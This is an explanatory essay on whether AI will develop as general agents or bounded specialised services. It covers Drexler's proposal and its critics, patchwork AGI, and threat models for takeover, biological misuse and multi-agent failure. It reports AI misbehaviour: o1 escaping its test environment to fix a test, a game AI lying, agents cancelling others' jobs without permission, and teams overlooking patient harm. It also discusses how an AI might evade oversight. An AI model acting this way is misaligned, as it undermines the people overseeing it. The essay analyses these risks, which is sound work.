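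Drexler begins by observing that AI development is itself a collection of tasks, such as designing a network, choosing its training settings and testing the result. In a 2018 talk of the same title, he gave examples of programs that already designed networks and chose training settings better than people did.

He then argues that bounded services can automate these tasks one at a time. As they do, AI technology improves faster and faster, but no system has to rewrite itself or want to become more intelligent. Human researchers supply the ideas at first, but fewer of their ideas are needed over time.

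The third step is that one of the services can develop new services. When an unfamiliar task comes up, this service builds a system for it, so the collection covers more and more of what people can do, eventually at a superhuman level. Drexler concludes that superhuman ability across all tasks does not require one general agent. The collection is general, and its products include agents such as self-driving cars.

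Drexler supports this by separating learning from competence. People call a child intelligent because the child learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because the expert can solve hard problems. An AI system could have either ability without the other. His favourite example is a superhuman translator with knowledge of chemistry, history and human psychology, all of which helps it translate books. It still only turns each string of characters it is given into another.

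Drexler makes two claims, that developers will divide intelligence among many systems and that most of these systems will not pursue goals of their own. The translator example supports the second claim but hardly the first, since a system that understands chemistry and psychology well enough to translate anything could probably do other work in those fields.

### Can separate services cover every task?

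Much of the criticism concerned the third step. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the report with Drexler, objected in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Thinking Complete, 2019) that many hard tasks do not split into parts. His example was writing the comments themselves, which required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's view that changed as he wrote. He could not see how one service might do the understanding and another the writing. An AI could still have separate parts internally, as the brain does, but Ngo thought it would work best if training determined what each part did. Drexler's services, by contrast, must have jobs that people can specify, since otherwise each lobe of the brain would count as a service.

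Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, drew the same lesson from the history of deep learning, as Hanson recounts in *How Lumpy AI Services?* on Overcoming Bias. In vision and language, one network trained on the whole task had come to outperform systems that people had divided into stages. Shah expected specialised services to arrive first, but he expected a general agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one. Drexler answers that such training can produce very good services of limited scope, which developers can then combine.

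Ngo also argued that services would duplicate one another. People use much the same mental faculties for most of what they do, so if many services need those faculties too, it is more efficient to build them once. A system that already has them could also learn new tasks quickly, without developers training a new service for each one.

In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander raised the problem of tasks with few past examples, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack. People handle these with common sense, drawn from knowing a little about thousands of subjects. Alexander reports Drexler's reply that an AI could have such broad knowledge, and even learn as it goes, and still be a service. This position is consistent, but such a system is general by any ordinary definition. The remaining disagreement is about whether it would also have to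 be an agent. Ngo complained that "service" might prove as vague as "AGI", and Drexler's reply gives his complaint some support.

In his talk, Drexler asked what reward could train a single learner to master organic chemistry, ancient Greek and tennis. That was a reasonable question in 2018, but we now have much of the answer, because language models learn both chemistry and Greek from one training task, predicting the next word.

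Drexler reassessed his report in 2023 and acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, one general technology was providing translation, summaries, computer code and medical answers. He accepted that this considerably weakened his argument that a general system would be too complicated to build, though he did not think it settled the matter. He also saw some support for his view, since developers could easily adapt a general model to a focused role. This is true, but it changes the forecast, because the services now depend on a general system that exists before they do and can do far more than any one of them requires.

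Hanson defended Drexler with an analogy from business. Marx and Engels expected a monopolist to take over each industry, but most scholars now think that even unregulated firms would not grow that large. A firm tends to make a part itself when the part has to fit closely with its other decisions or when a supplier contract would be hard to write. Otherwise, it does better to buy the part. Hanson thinks that people who expect a single unified AI are making the same mistake, and he notes that even today's best systems have considerable internal structure.

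The analogy is more convincing for organisations than for models. A firm that enters a new line of business needs more staff and managers, whose interests may conflict, whereas a model that learns another language needs only some extra capacity, as the multilingual experiments showed.

### Why tools might become agents

The other main criticism concerned agency. A "tool AI" only gives information or advice and leaves the action to people. Holden Karnofsky, who proposed the idea in 2011, used the example of Google Maps, which ranks the possible routes and shows the best one but has no goal of getting the driver to take it. The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such tools will lose out to agents for two reasons, one economic and one about intelligence.

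The economic reason is that people are slow. If a person takes up a share h of the time a job requires, and AI makes the rest of the job s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If a trader who approves each order accounts for half the delay, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. This is an example of Amdahl's law, from computer engineering. People can also make the results worse. In a form of chess where humans and engines played as teams, the humans at first added a lot by choosing among the engines' suggestions. From about 2007, human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

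Drexler replies to such arguments that people in charge will not want to give up power, and that strategy unfolds slowly enough for them to choose between options that AI systems prepare. Amdahl's law supports him as long as the AI is slow. Suppose an AI works on a plan for 99 days and a person then takes one day to review it. Skipping the review saves 1% of the time. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, it finishes in about a day, and the review takes up about half the total time. The pressure to skip the review therefore grows as AI gets faster.

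The blogger Peter McCluskey considered a similar case, in which people check each stage of an AI-run search for a cancer cure. He thought the checks might delay the cure by hours, or perhaps by months. Most people would probably accept the delay for safety, but he found the example uncomfortably close to one in which they would not. He was about 50% confident that Drexler's approach, with ordinary vigilance by developers, would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe.

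Ngo imagined a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice. The company then has little reason to keep the executive, and may end up with one combined system whose goal is to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and takes it more seriously than other threat models. Ngo also doubted that every part of a collection of services could stay bounded. Something has to decide which services to combine for a new task, and doing this well would require a broad understanding of the world and the ability to carry out long plans. He guessed that Drexler would divide this overseer into services too, which again raises the question of how well such a division would work.

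Gwern's second reason is that acting helps a system to learn and think. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up. A medical researcher comparing several drugs, for example, can look at early results and assign new patients to the most promising drugs, which often identifies the best drug with fewer patients than a fixed plan would need. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool, because the agent can always choose to just answer the question.

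As Gwern points out, this assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting does not help. The proof also leaves out price and reliability. It compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but the tools on sale might still be better for a customer than the agents on sale. The programming contest, where OpenAI's o3 checked its own answers, does give some support to the more general point about learning.

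Alexander remained unsure whether thinking can stay separate from agency as problems get harder, and whether agents might be easier to train than services. Drexler partly conceded the second point in 2023, writing that language models suggest general agents are easier to develop than he had thought. A model with no goals of its own can play a character who has them. He still saw little value in general agents compared with services, but expected developers to build them.

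### Ease of use, unknown tasks and coordination

Whether companies prefer one system or many depends partly on costs unrelated to the nature of intelligence. In 2020 the researcher Ben Garfinkel said on a podcast that it is often easier to build two specialised systems than one that does both jobs well. Similarly, larger organisms have more specialised cells, and more complex economies have more specialised workers. In the discussion that followed, Garfinkel and others suggested several advantages of general systems besides their usefulness when data is scarce.

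One advantage of general models is that they are easier to use. Someone who wants a sentence in French can ask a general model in plain English, whereas each specialised program has its own commands to learn. The user can also ask for something that no one has built a specialised program for.

A general model also has an advantage when a company does not know in advance which tasks it will need done. Specialising is worthwhile only if there is enough work for the specialist. In the earlier illustration, where a specialist cost $200,000 to make, that meant about $216,000 worth of work. Suppose a company has five tasks that would each cost $1 million a year with a general model, and a thousand that would each cost $10,000. It should build specialists for the five and use the general model for the rest, even though the small tasks cost twice as much in total.

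A supporter of Drexler could reply that AI will make new specialists much cheaper. If one cost $2,000, it would pay for itself after about $2,160 worth of work, and all 1,005 tasks would justify a specialist. But somebody would still have to test each specialist and replace it when it became outdated. The cheapest way to make specialists at present is to adapt a general model, so people would still need a general system, though they would use it directly less often.

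Garfinkel's third point was that separate systems have to coordinate. Three people who cook a meal together spend some of their effort deciding who does what and tracking progress. Twenty specialised systems form 190 pairs that might need to exchange work. A shared format reduces this to 20 connections, one for each system, but a system may still leave out something the next one needs to know. These problems are worst for tasks like Ngo's essay, where each part depends on all the others.

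These considerations favour using general models by default and specialised ones for work that is frequent, predictable and easy to separate from the rest.

### The forecasts and the AI of 2026

By late 2026 the leading AI companies were selling general models that act as agents, call other programs as tools and divide large jobs among teams. None of the forecasts described this exactly.

| Forecast | Who made it | How it looks in late 2026 |
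| --- | --- | --- |
| A database of handwritten facts is a promising basis for AI | Hanson | Wrong |
| Improvements will spread between developers | Hanson | Mostly right |
| An AI that can do research will be able to learn many other jobs | Yudkowsky | Right so far |
| One AI will probably leap far ahead of everything else | Yudkowsky | Has not happened |
| AI will do its work as bounded services | Drexler | Right about many uses, but the same general models provide them |
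| General agents will add little value | Drexler | Probably wrong, judging by what companies build |
| Agents will displace tools | Gwern | Partly right, and increasingly so |

Drexler predicted how people would use AI better than he predicted what they would build. Many customers do buy bounded results, such as a sorted document or a piece of code. A team of agents also resembles his picture, because each agent has a limited job. But the agents are often copies of one general model with different instructions, and any of them could do another's job if given its instructions. Specialised systems are also still used, for instance at the hedge fund and in chess, where a general model can call them.

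Commercial demand has counted against his view of agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that companies are trying to make their models act as agents because customers want this. It adds that developers could not keep the models passive just by choosing to, since training a model to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a test that was not working. A single incident cannot establish such a tendency, but companies clearly have a commercial motive to build agents.

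Yudkowsky can fairly say that the events of 2026 do not yet test his main prediction. He expected the leap to come at about the time when an AI understands AI research well enough to redesign itself. So far, several companies have stayed close together. In the comparison of answers to doctors' questions, for example, general models from three companies got almost the same ratings. Hanson would expect this, but it would also be true just before a leap.

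### The patchwork hypothesis

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a newer paper from Google DeepMind, suggests that a network of agents might reach AGI before any single agent does, because its members have different skills and tools and can pass work to one another. The paper calls the result a "patchwork AGI".

One example is a report on a company's finances. Agent A takes on the job and asks agent B to find news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

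The economic part of the argument is close to Drexler's. The best general model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses use cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if the best model became much cheaper, a specialised one might still cost slightly less. The software around an agent also specialises it, because that software often contains instructions and checks that help in one field but hinder work in others. Shared formats make it easier for agents to find and use one another's skills. Examples are the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to each other. Tomašev and colleagues think these formats could matter as much as the skills. If connecting agents stays difficult and expensive, the network will remain sparse and a patchwork AGI will take longer to appear.

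Drexler's services do what somebody ordered, whereas a patchwork might form without anyone planning it. It might not even need a coordinator, because agents could buy skills from each other in a market. If the agents set the goals and also hired humans, but only for narrow jobs such as physical work, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the whole system as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

The hypothesis depends on the agents having different strengths. Suppose three agents can each do 60 out of 100 tasks. If their failures are unrelated, between them they can do about 94 (1 − 0.4³ = 0.936). If they all fail at the same 40, three agents are no better than one unless they can combine partial solutions. Tomašev and colleagues mention that agents may be copies of one model, which makes it easier for them to cooperate, but copies are also likely to fail at the same tasks. Choosing the right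 agent for each task is also difficult, as it was in the routing experiments.

The case for a patchwork coming first has also weakened since the paper appeared in December 2025. The paper said that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person more than three hours, but by late 2026 the best ones often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A single general model that can use a search engine and run code can now do the work of all four agents in the financial example, though a company might still use four to save time or money.

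A network could nevertheless do more than its best member, as a research institute can do more than its best scientist. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, therefore plans for general intelligence in either a single model or a network. It would be harder to recognise in a network, because testers can examine a single model before its release but a network has no release date. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems in many fields that no member can solve alone, and for clusters of agents that keep exchanging large amounts of information. The change could be gradual, or sudden if somebody introduced a better program for assigning tasks to existing agents.

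## Does an AI need to be general to be dangerous?

Knowing whether companies will build specialists, generalists or networks of both helps us judge the danger only if we also know which of these could do serious harm. Some people find specialisation reassuring because they expect specialised systems to become so good that no general AI could take control from humans. Others think only general systems are dangerous, so a world of specialists would be fairly safe.

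### Would better specialists stop a general AI?

The argument that specialists would make it harder for an AI to take control has three premises. First, taking control of a country, let alone the world, would require many abilities, such as strategy, persuasion, hacking, engineering and managing large organisations. Second, the best performer at each of these will be a specialist, whether human or AI. Third, others would resist, so an agent could succeed only if it were close to the best at all of them.

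Few people dispute that an AI would need many abilities to escape human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a panel of experts from many countries, lists seven that could matter: acting autonomously, deceiving people, inferring what they believe and want, knowing its own situation, evading oversight, persuading people, and copying itself. Experts disagree about which combination an AI would need and how strong each ability would have to be.

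Hardly anyone is a leading hacker, diplomat and engineer at once, which is the main reason it is plausible that specialists will always lead. If eight abilities were unrelated, only one person in 10^24 would be in the top thousandth for all of them, though human abilities are related to some extent. General AI models are less limited in this way because developers can train them on every subject in parallel. A new model is usually better than the last at most tasks, although chess has been an exception. General models have also overtaken specialised ones at programming, which hacking depends on.

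Even if specialised systems were the best at every task, a general AI might be able to use them, as a chatbot can use a chess engine. A powerful specialised system would give defenders an advantage if nobody else could use it, but many such systems are free to download. If both sides have the same tools, the outcome depends on who directs them better.

Directing specialists well is a skill of its own. The discussion of Stuart Armstrong's essay *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* includes the example of an expedition like Columbus's. Its leader has to divide time between seeking money from royalty, inspecting the ships and testing the crew, and each decision affects the others. A leader who was second-rate at all three could still succeed by balancing them well. Similarly, chief executives are rarely the best lawyers or engineers in their companies.

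The argument also assumes that specialised systems would be used to defend against a general one. Stockfish is far better at chess than any general model, but that would not stop a general model from breaking into a bank's computers. A specialised intrusion-detection system might, if the bank had installed it and someone acted on its alerts. The attacking AI would only have to beat the staff and tools the bank had at the time, which might not include the best specialised system available.

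The argument is still right that relative ability matters. A general AI would be much less likely to take control if many systems of similar ability were guarding against it than if it were far ahead of all other systems. But this would be equally true if those systems were all general, so they would not need to be specialised.

### Is there a sharp line between general systems and the rest?

The essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* defends a strong form of the opposite view, that general intelligence is all or nothing. It compares general intelligence to Turing-completeness, a property of some computing systems. A Turing-complete system can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, while a system that just misses being Turing-complete cannot. By analogy, a general mind can form whatever new concepts a problem requires, and anything short of that is fundamentally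 more limited.

If this is right, systems that are not general will never be able to transform the world, so they are not the main danger. It would also mean that developers cannot make a system that invents powerful technologies but is unable to deceive or plot, because both depend on the same general ability. The essay compares this to building an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones.

The analogy shows that some abilities have a sharp threshold, but it doesn't show that intelligence does. Turing-completeness concerns what a system could compute with unlimited resources, while harm depends on what it can do with the resources it has. The essay allows that a newly general system might be weak, with specialised habits still determining most of its behaviour. Its power would then grow gradually, even if it had become general suddenly.

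Language models are also hard to reconcile with this view. In 2026 such models proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, yet the essay argues that language models are not general, because they apply a huge stock of patterns learned in training and cannot develop new ones. Either a system can do important intellectual work without being general, or these models are general and the sudden leap in power that the essay expects did not occur.

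A specialised system could also be dangerous if it were very good at one thing that can do great damage, even without being able to transform science or plan a takeover.

### Armstrong's model

In his 2014 essay, Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, still considered general systems the most worrying kind, but suspected that general intelligence might be much harder to build than people assumed. A generalist might be far weaker than a specialist.

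Wei Dai, a computer engineer, objected that evolution suggests general intelligence is a good route to specialised skill. Humans have learned to specialise in thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering and programming. If building a general intelligence and letting it specialise were a poor way to become good at a particular task, we would expect evolution to have filled those niches first with species whose intelligence suited each one. Armstrong replied that most animals do have very specialised minds, and that human success might only show that a modest amount of understanding and planning can achieve a lot, especially when each generation can build on the last.

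The objection is weaker for AI than for animals. No species could evolve to fill the niche of chemical engineer, because the niche did not exist until humans created it. Programmers can design a specialist for a task once the task exists, and they soon made a chess program that no human can beat. But evolution gives some evidence that generality is valuable when new tasks keep appearing.

Armstrong took from Wei Dai's comment that a being with very little of one important ability would lose to a more balanced one. He built this into a small model, in which an intelligence has three abilities, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

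power = social ability × spatial ability × scientific ability

Because the abilities are multiplied together, a system that completely lacks one has no power. He then supposed that three different systems would take equal effort to build.

| System | Abilities | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generalist | (10, 10, 10) | 1,000 |
| Partial specialist | (20, 20, 5) | 2,000 |
| Strong specialist | (100, 5, 5) | 2,500 |

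The strong specialist is the most powerful, even though multiplying abilities favours balance. Raising one of its weak abilities from 5 to 6 would add 20% to its power, while raising its best ability from 100 to 101 would add only 1%. It still wins because Armstrong assumed that specialising greatly increases the main ability and takes relatively little from the others. If its other abilities stay at 5, a specialist needs more than 40 in its main ability to beat the generalist, which gets 10 in each ability for the same effort. If the strong specialist's other abilities fell to 1, its power would be only 100.

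Armstrong concluded that the most effective and dangerous AI might have the bare minimum of general intelligence and an overwhelming advantage in one area. One reader pictured such a system as brilliant at manipulating people and gaining power, but stupid about how to use it.

The conclusion also depends on how well specialists combine. Suppose we combine a social specialist, (100, 5, 5), with a spatial one, (5, 100, 5). In Armstrong's pessimistic case, they interfere with each other so much that the result is (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205, which is less than the 2,500 each had alone. If they combined perfectly, the result would be (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000.

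The pair takes twice the effort of a single system, so it is fair to compare it with a generalist that also took twice the effort. If the extra effort doubled each of the generalist's abilities, it would have (20, 20, 20) and a power of 8,000, which is more than the badly combined pair but far less than the perfectly combined one. A pair with (40, 40, 5) would also have a power of 8,000, so two specialists could lose more than half of their main abilities when combined and still match the generalist.

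Nobody knew in 2014 how well AI systems would combine, and the evidence since is mixed. Distilling several specialists into one model, or letting a language model call a chess engine, preserves most of their skill, but merging weights or routing questions among similar models can lose much of it. A successful combination is a general system, however narrow its parts are. Armstrong's lone specialist is a more serious rival to general systems if combining fails.

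Wei Dai added that a purely narrow tool stops being narrow when a person uses it. In Armstrong's model, a tool with scores of (100, 0, 0) has no power by itself, and a person with (5, 5, 5) has a power of 125. If the person can make full use of the tool, together they have (100, 5, 5), the same scores as Armstrong's strong specialist.

### A drug designer with a badly stated goal

In a companion piece, *An example of deadly non-general AI*, Armstrong described a narrow system that could be deadly without anybody meaning harm. He credited part of the idea to the philosopher Toby Ord. The system designs medicines and knows only about biology and how diseases spread. Its makers tell it to reduce human mortality in 50 years' time. They also require each drug to qualify for official approval by improving patients' health somewhat and killing nobody during trials that last a few years.

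The goal is flawed because fewer people die each year in a smaller population. If one person in a hundred dies each year, a population of eight billion has 80 million deaths a year, and a population of eight million has 80,000. The system could therefore meet its goal with a drug that passes every trial and causes sterility or death many years later. It treats the regulators' requirements as facts about which designs are acceptable, with no intention of deceiving the regulators and no knowledge that they exist.

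Several readers answered that people would notice. A system that knows nothing of human minds has no reason to hide its plan, so its operators could ask for a full explanation, see the problem and correct the goal. But such a system might also be unable to explain itself. Armstrong suggested that it might just list the predicted benefits of a drug, including lower mortality, without anyone realising why mortality would fall. And if the operators rejected every plan they could see was faulty, they might end up accepting one with a fault they had missed.

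Other readers doubted that the system would be narrow. One argued that telling the living from the dead would require the kind of understanding that people take for granted. Armstrong replied that a simple test, such as whether the heart has stopped, would probably be enough for designing drugs. The objection that the system would have to predict the size of the real human population is harder to answer, because that prediction involves much more than how a drug affects a body.

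A sensible developer would also state the goal as a lower risk of death for each patient, which would remove the incentive to shrink the population. For the disaster to happen, somebody would also have to give the drug to an enormous number of people before its late effects appeared. The example is better as evidence that a system can do harm without understanding people than as a forecast of how a disaster would happen. Armstrong thought a general system with the same goal would be more threatening, because it could plan for what humans might do to stop it.

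### The generality that different threats require

Armstrong's examples suggest asking, for each threat model, what the AI system would have to do itself and what people or other systems would contribute.

| Threat model | What the AI must do | What others contribute | Generality the AI needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A misaligned agent takes control | Make long plans, evade oversight and respond to resistance | Access to computers, money or equipment | High |
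| Someone misuses a biological design tool | One technical step | The aim, the plan and the laboratory work | Little outside biology |
| Many systems fail together | Its own limited job | The way they divide up the work | None in principle |

A misaligned agent needs the most generality, because it has to improvise against people trying to stop it. In the discussion of his essay, Armstrong pointed out that a narrow system can try only one approach to taking over a society, while a general one can search through many.

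A specialised system can have individual abilities on the international panel's list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a game-playing AI that failed to answer another player, then gave the false excuse that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The AI was deceptive, but it had no way to use deception outside the game.

The abilities also have to work together. Suppose a takeover requires seven steps, and an AI has a 90% chance of succeeding at each. If the chances are independent, it has a 48% chance of completing all seven. If its chance at each step is only 50%, the total falls below 1%. As in Armstrong's model, weak abilities limit what strong ones can achieve. But if the AI could fail without anyone noticing, it could keep trying. Even with a 50% chance at each step, 100 independent attempts would give it about a 54% chance of succeeding at least once. Monitoring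 therefore matters most while AI systems are still unreliable.

In February 2026 the international panel judged that AI agents could not yet operate on their own for long enough to cause such a loss of control. That judgement is already dated, since agents can now complete much longer tasks. The panel also named two other conditions, which have not changed: the AI would need a tendency to use its abilities against human control, and people would have to deploy it where it could do so.

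### Misuse of biological tools

Specialised AI worries governments most in biology. Some AI models learn from biological data, such as protein or gene sequences, and can design biological molecules or predict how they will behave. These models help researchers develop medicines and vaccines, but some could also help to make a pathogen or toxin more harmful. *AI and biotechnology*, from Germany's parliamentary office of technology assessment (TAB), treats them as a separate concern from language models, which might spread dangerous knowledge, and from the automation of laboratories.

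A biological model can be dangerous without any information about governments or police, because the person misusing it supplies the aim and the plan, as in Wei Dai's argument. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have used one such model to design a virus very different from known ones, though it infects only bacteria. Other researchers took a tool for making molecules less toxic and, with trivial changes, used it to make them more toxic.

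These tools have fewer safeguards than chatbots. The same report cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. In another study, 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, so about one in seven of the best tools was both risky and open to anyone.

These numbers describe the tools, not the chance of an attack. Many AI-generated designs do not work, and only laboratory tests can show which ones do. An attacker would also need equipment, materials and practical skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that the added danger depends on the combination of the model, the user's expertise, access to laboratories and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. It also says it is unclear how much a freely available model adds to what an attacker could already find in published data.

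Researchers have drawn different conclusions from this evidence. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), a paper on a family of protein models, describes the disagreement. Some researchers consider current biological tools very capable but unlikely to increase real-world risk. Others think AI is highly likely to make it considerably easier to develop biological or chemical weapons. Both views could be true if language models were the main source of help, because the second covers all AI, not just biological tools.

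General models can supply what a specialised tool and its user lack. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, according to the international panel. A general model can also choose a biological tool, prepare its input and interpret its output for somebody who has never used one. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that combining an AI agent with a biological tool may create risks that testers would miss if they examined each separately. The combination could let less skilled people use existing tools and help experts develop worse threats than before.

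The forum adds that safeguards inside a biological tool are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore, bypass or disable them. In Armstrong's terms, the result again depends on how well the agent and the tool combine, and so far they combine imperfectly. *2025 in Review*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes tests in which agents could use protein-design tools but did not apply them consistently.

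*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic found five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 of people using its general models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Two involved research on making dangerous viruses more potent. Scientists also do such research to understand how pandemics start, which makes misuse hard to tell from legitimate work. Anthropic did not regard the cases as evidence that an attack was imminent. In a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% believed that AI already makes the development of a biological weapon meaningfully more likely, or will within two to three years. They worried most about AI helping less skilled people and states.

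Biological AI can cause harm without anyone intending it. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that official assessments have concentrated on deliberate misuse and paid too little attention to accidents. If AI allows more people to attempt ambitious experiments, some will work in poorly equipped laboratories or have little safety training. A specialised tool could contribute to an accident by giving a careless user exactly what they asked for.

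Rules that apply only to general AI can therefore miss some of the risk, or leave regulators arguing over what counts as general. For example, a biological model that people can adapt to many tasks within biology is "general-purpose" by the international panel's definition but specialised by the one used here, and the label doesn't change what the model can do with a virus.

### Failures among many systems

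Harm can also come from systems that each do a limited job properly. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, partly because automated programs that could do nothing but trade were reacting to one another. Language-model agents are far more general, but recent experiments suggest that dividing work among them can create similar problems.

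*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams made from the same model. In one task, each agent or team had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and sending one home cost $500.

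No program could meet both the cost goal and the treatment goal, so the agents had to choose between saving money and saving lives. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and a program had to treat at least 27 people to meet the treatment goal. Even if it treated only those 27 and sent the other 73 home, the average cost would be $1,445, which was over the cost goal. A single agent wrote the whole program, while in each team a manager divided the work among eight programmers.

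With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and 1 and 5 points for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So neither a model's general ability nor its result on the other task predicted how safely a team of its copies would behave.

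The main explanation for the sepsis result was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but the difference was only about 4 points among runs that matched on these three behaviours. Another language model judged the behaviours from the agents' records, so some of its judgements may be wrong. The behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

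An experiment that changed the agents' responsibilities gives stronger evidence. When one programmer became responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any part of it, the teams improved by 26 points on average. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised the gain to 32 points. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, so teams of other models might behave differently.

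All of these agents were general models given narrow jobs, and any of them could have tested the complete program. A component with narrow abilities could not have detected the problem, so a system built from such components would depend even more on somebody checking the whole system. However, the experiment did not include any narrow components, and they might also be easier to test thoroughly in advance.

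The agents in those teams had a common task. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead studied agents that each worked for a different person but shared something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compared these groups with a single agent that served everyone, across 77 scenarios.

In the computing scenarios, researchers' agents had to decide which jobs to run overnight. Groups of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the single agent. The groups did worse partly because many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Agents based on some other models often cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without permission, although groups usually did better overall when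 this happened.

At the clinic, agents had to fit in urgent patients by moving routine appointments. When the facts about each patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 groups found timely appointments for 70% of urgent patients and the single agent for 85%. In 80% of the failures, at least one agent knew every relevant fact by the end, so missing information was usually not the reason.

The single agent had an unfair advantage because it received everybody's requests directly, though a real organisation would give up the same advantage by dividing the work. The groups' poor performance was also avoidable. The Opus 5 groups' success rate over all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3% when they were told to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. The single agent achieved 84.3% without those instructions.

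Missed appointments are far less serious than a global catastrophe, and neither study measured how failures might spread through an economy. The international panel wrote in February 2026 that evidence of such failures in real use was still limited, but warned that agents built on the same model could all make the same mistake. Paliskara and colleagues point to two later, more serious incidents: an attack on the AI company Hugging Face and the hijacking of a public wiki by a group of agents. Both involved general agents, so they are also relevant to fears about misaligned ones.

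In a company's own team of agents, a manager can appoint one to look after safety. This is much harder when agents belonging to strangers meet in a market or a shared booking system, as they would in a patchwork AGI that nobody planned, because no one may have the authority to put an agent in charge.

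## Would it be safer to build only specialised systems?

A misaligned AI would probably have to be general to take control from people, so companies could avoid that danger by building only specialised systems. Misuse and failures among many systems would still be possible. Whether this is a good plan depends on how many of the benefits of general AI it would give up, whether specialised systems are easier to test, and whether a system built for one task stays confined to it.

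### What people would give up

*We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, an essay posted on two online forums, argues that people would give up little they need by building only specialised AI. A car can't fly and a plane can't take you to the supermarket, but together such machines have produced a world that would seem magical to someone from the 17th century. The author expects specialised AI to bring self-driving cars, automated factories and cures for most diseases. The author also thinks a system like AlphaFold would never try to gain power or protect itself, because it doesn't need a model of the world that includes itself.

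The essay concedes that a self-improving general AI could do things that no network of specialised systems could, and that building all those systems might cost more. It still argues for specialised systems because nobody knows how to align a general AI, and a misaligned one would be far worse than having none.

One objection is that tools like AlphaFold would matter much less than general AI workers. Medical progress depends on manufacturing and distribution as well as discovery. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners also needed other industries, such as large plants for liquefying helium. Unlike a protein model, general AI workers could help build such industries. On this view, the abilities that make general AI useful also make it dangerous.

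Aguirre, a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, answers in the book-length essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the world already has millions of capable scientists and engineers, who need better tools more than they need replacements. Aguirre accepts that cures would take longer without general AI, but argues that people can still enjoy its benefits later, whereas a catastrophe would be permanent.

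People who die in the meantime would miss those benefits, so the argument depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Suppose general AI would bring cures ten years sooner, and each year of delay means five million more deaths. Waiting would then lead to 50 million deaths. A 1% chance that general AI kills all eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so waiting is better. At 0.5%, the figure is 40 million, and waiting is worse. This calculation leaves out future generations, which would strengthen the case for waiting if counted, and assumes that waiting would remove the risk.

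### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

Aguirre thinks the most acute risks come from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, and that generality isn't dangerous by itself. He defines autonomy as acting without human direction, generality as handling a wide range of tasks and adapting to new ones, and intelligence as doing mental work well. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very intelligent. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is very intelligent but narrow. He thinks systems with two of the three properties need careful management, and he wants governments to prevent systems that match or exceed top human experts in all three, at least until someone can guarantee control over them.

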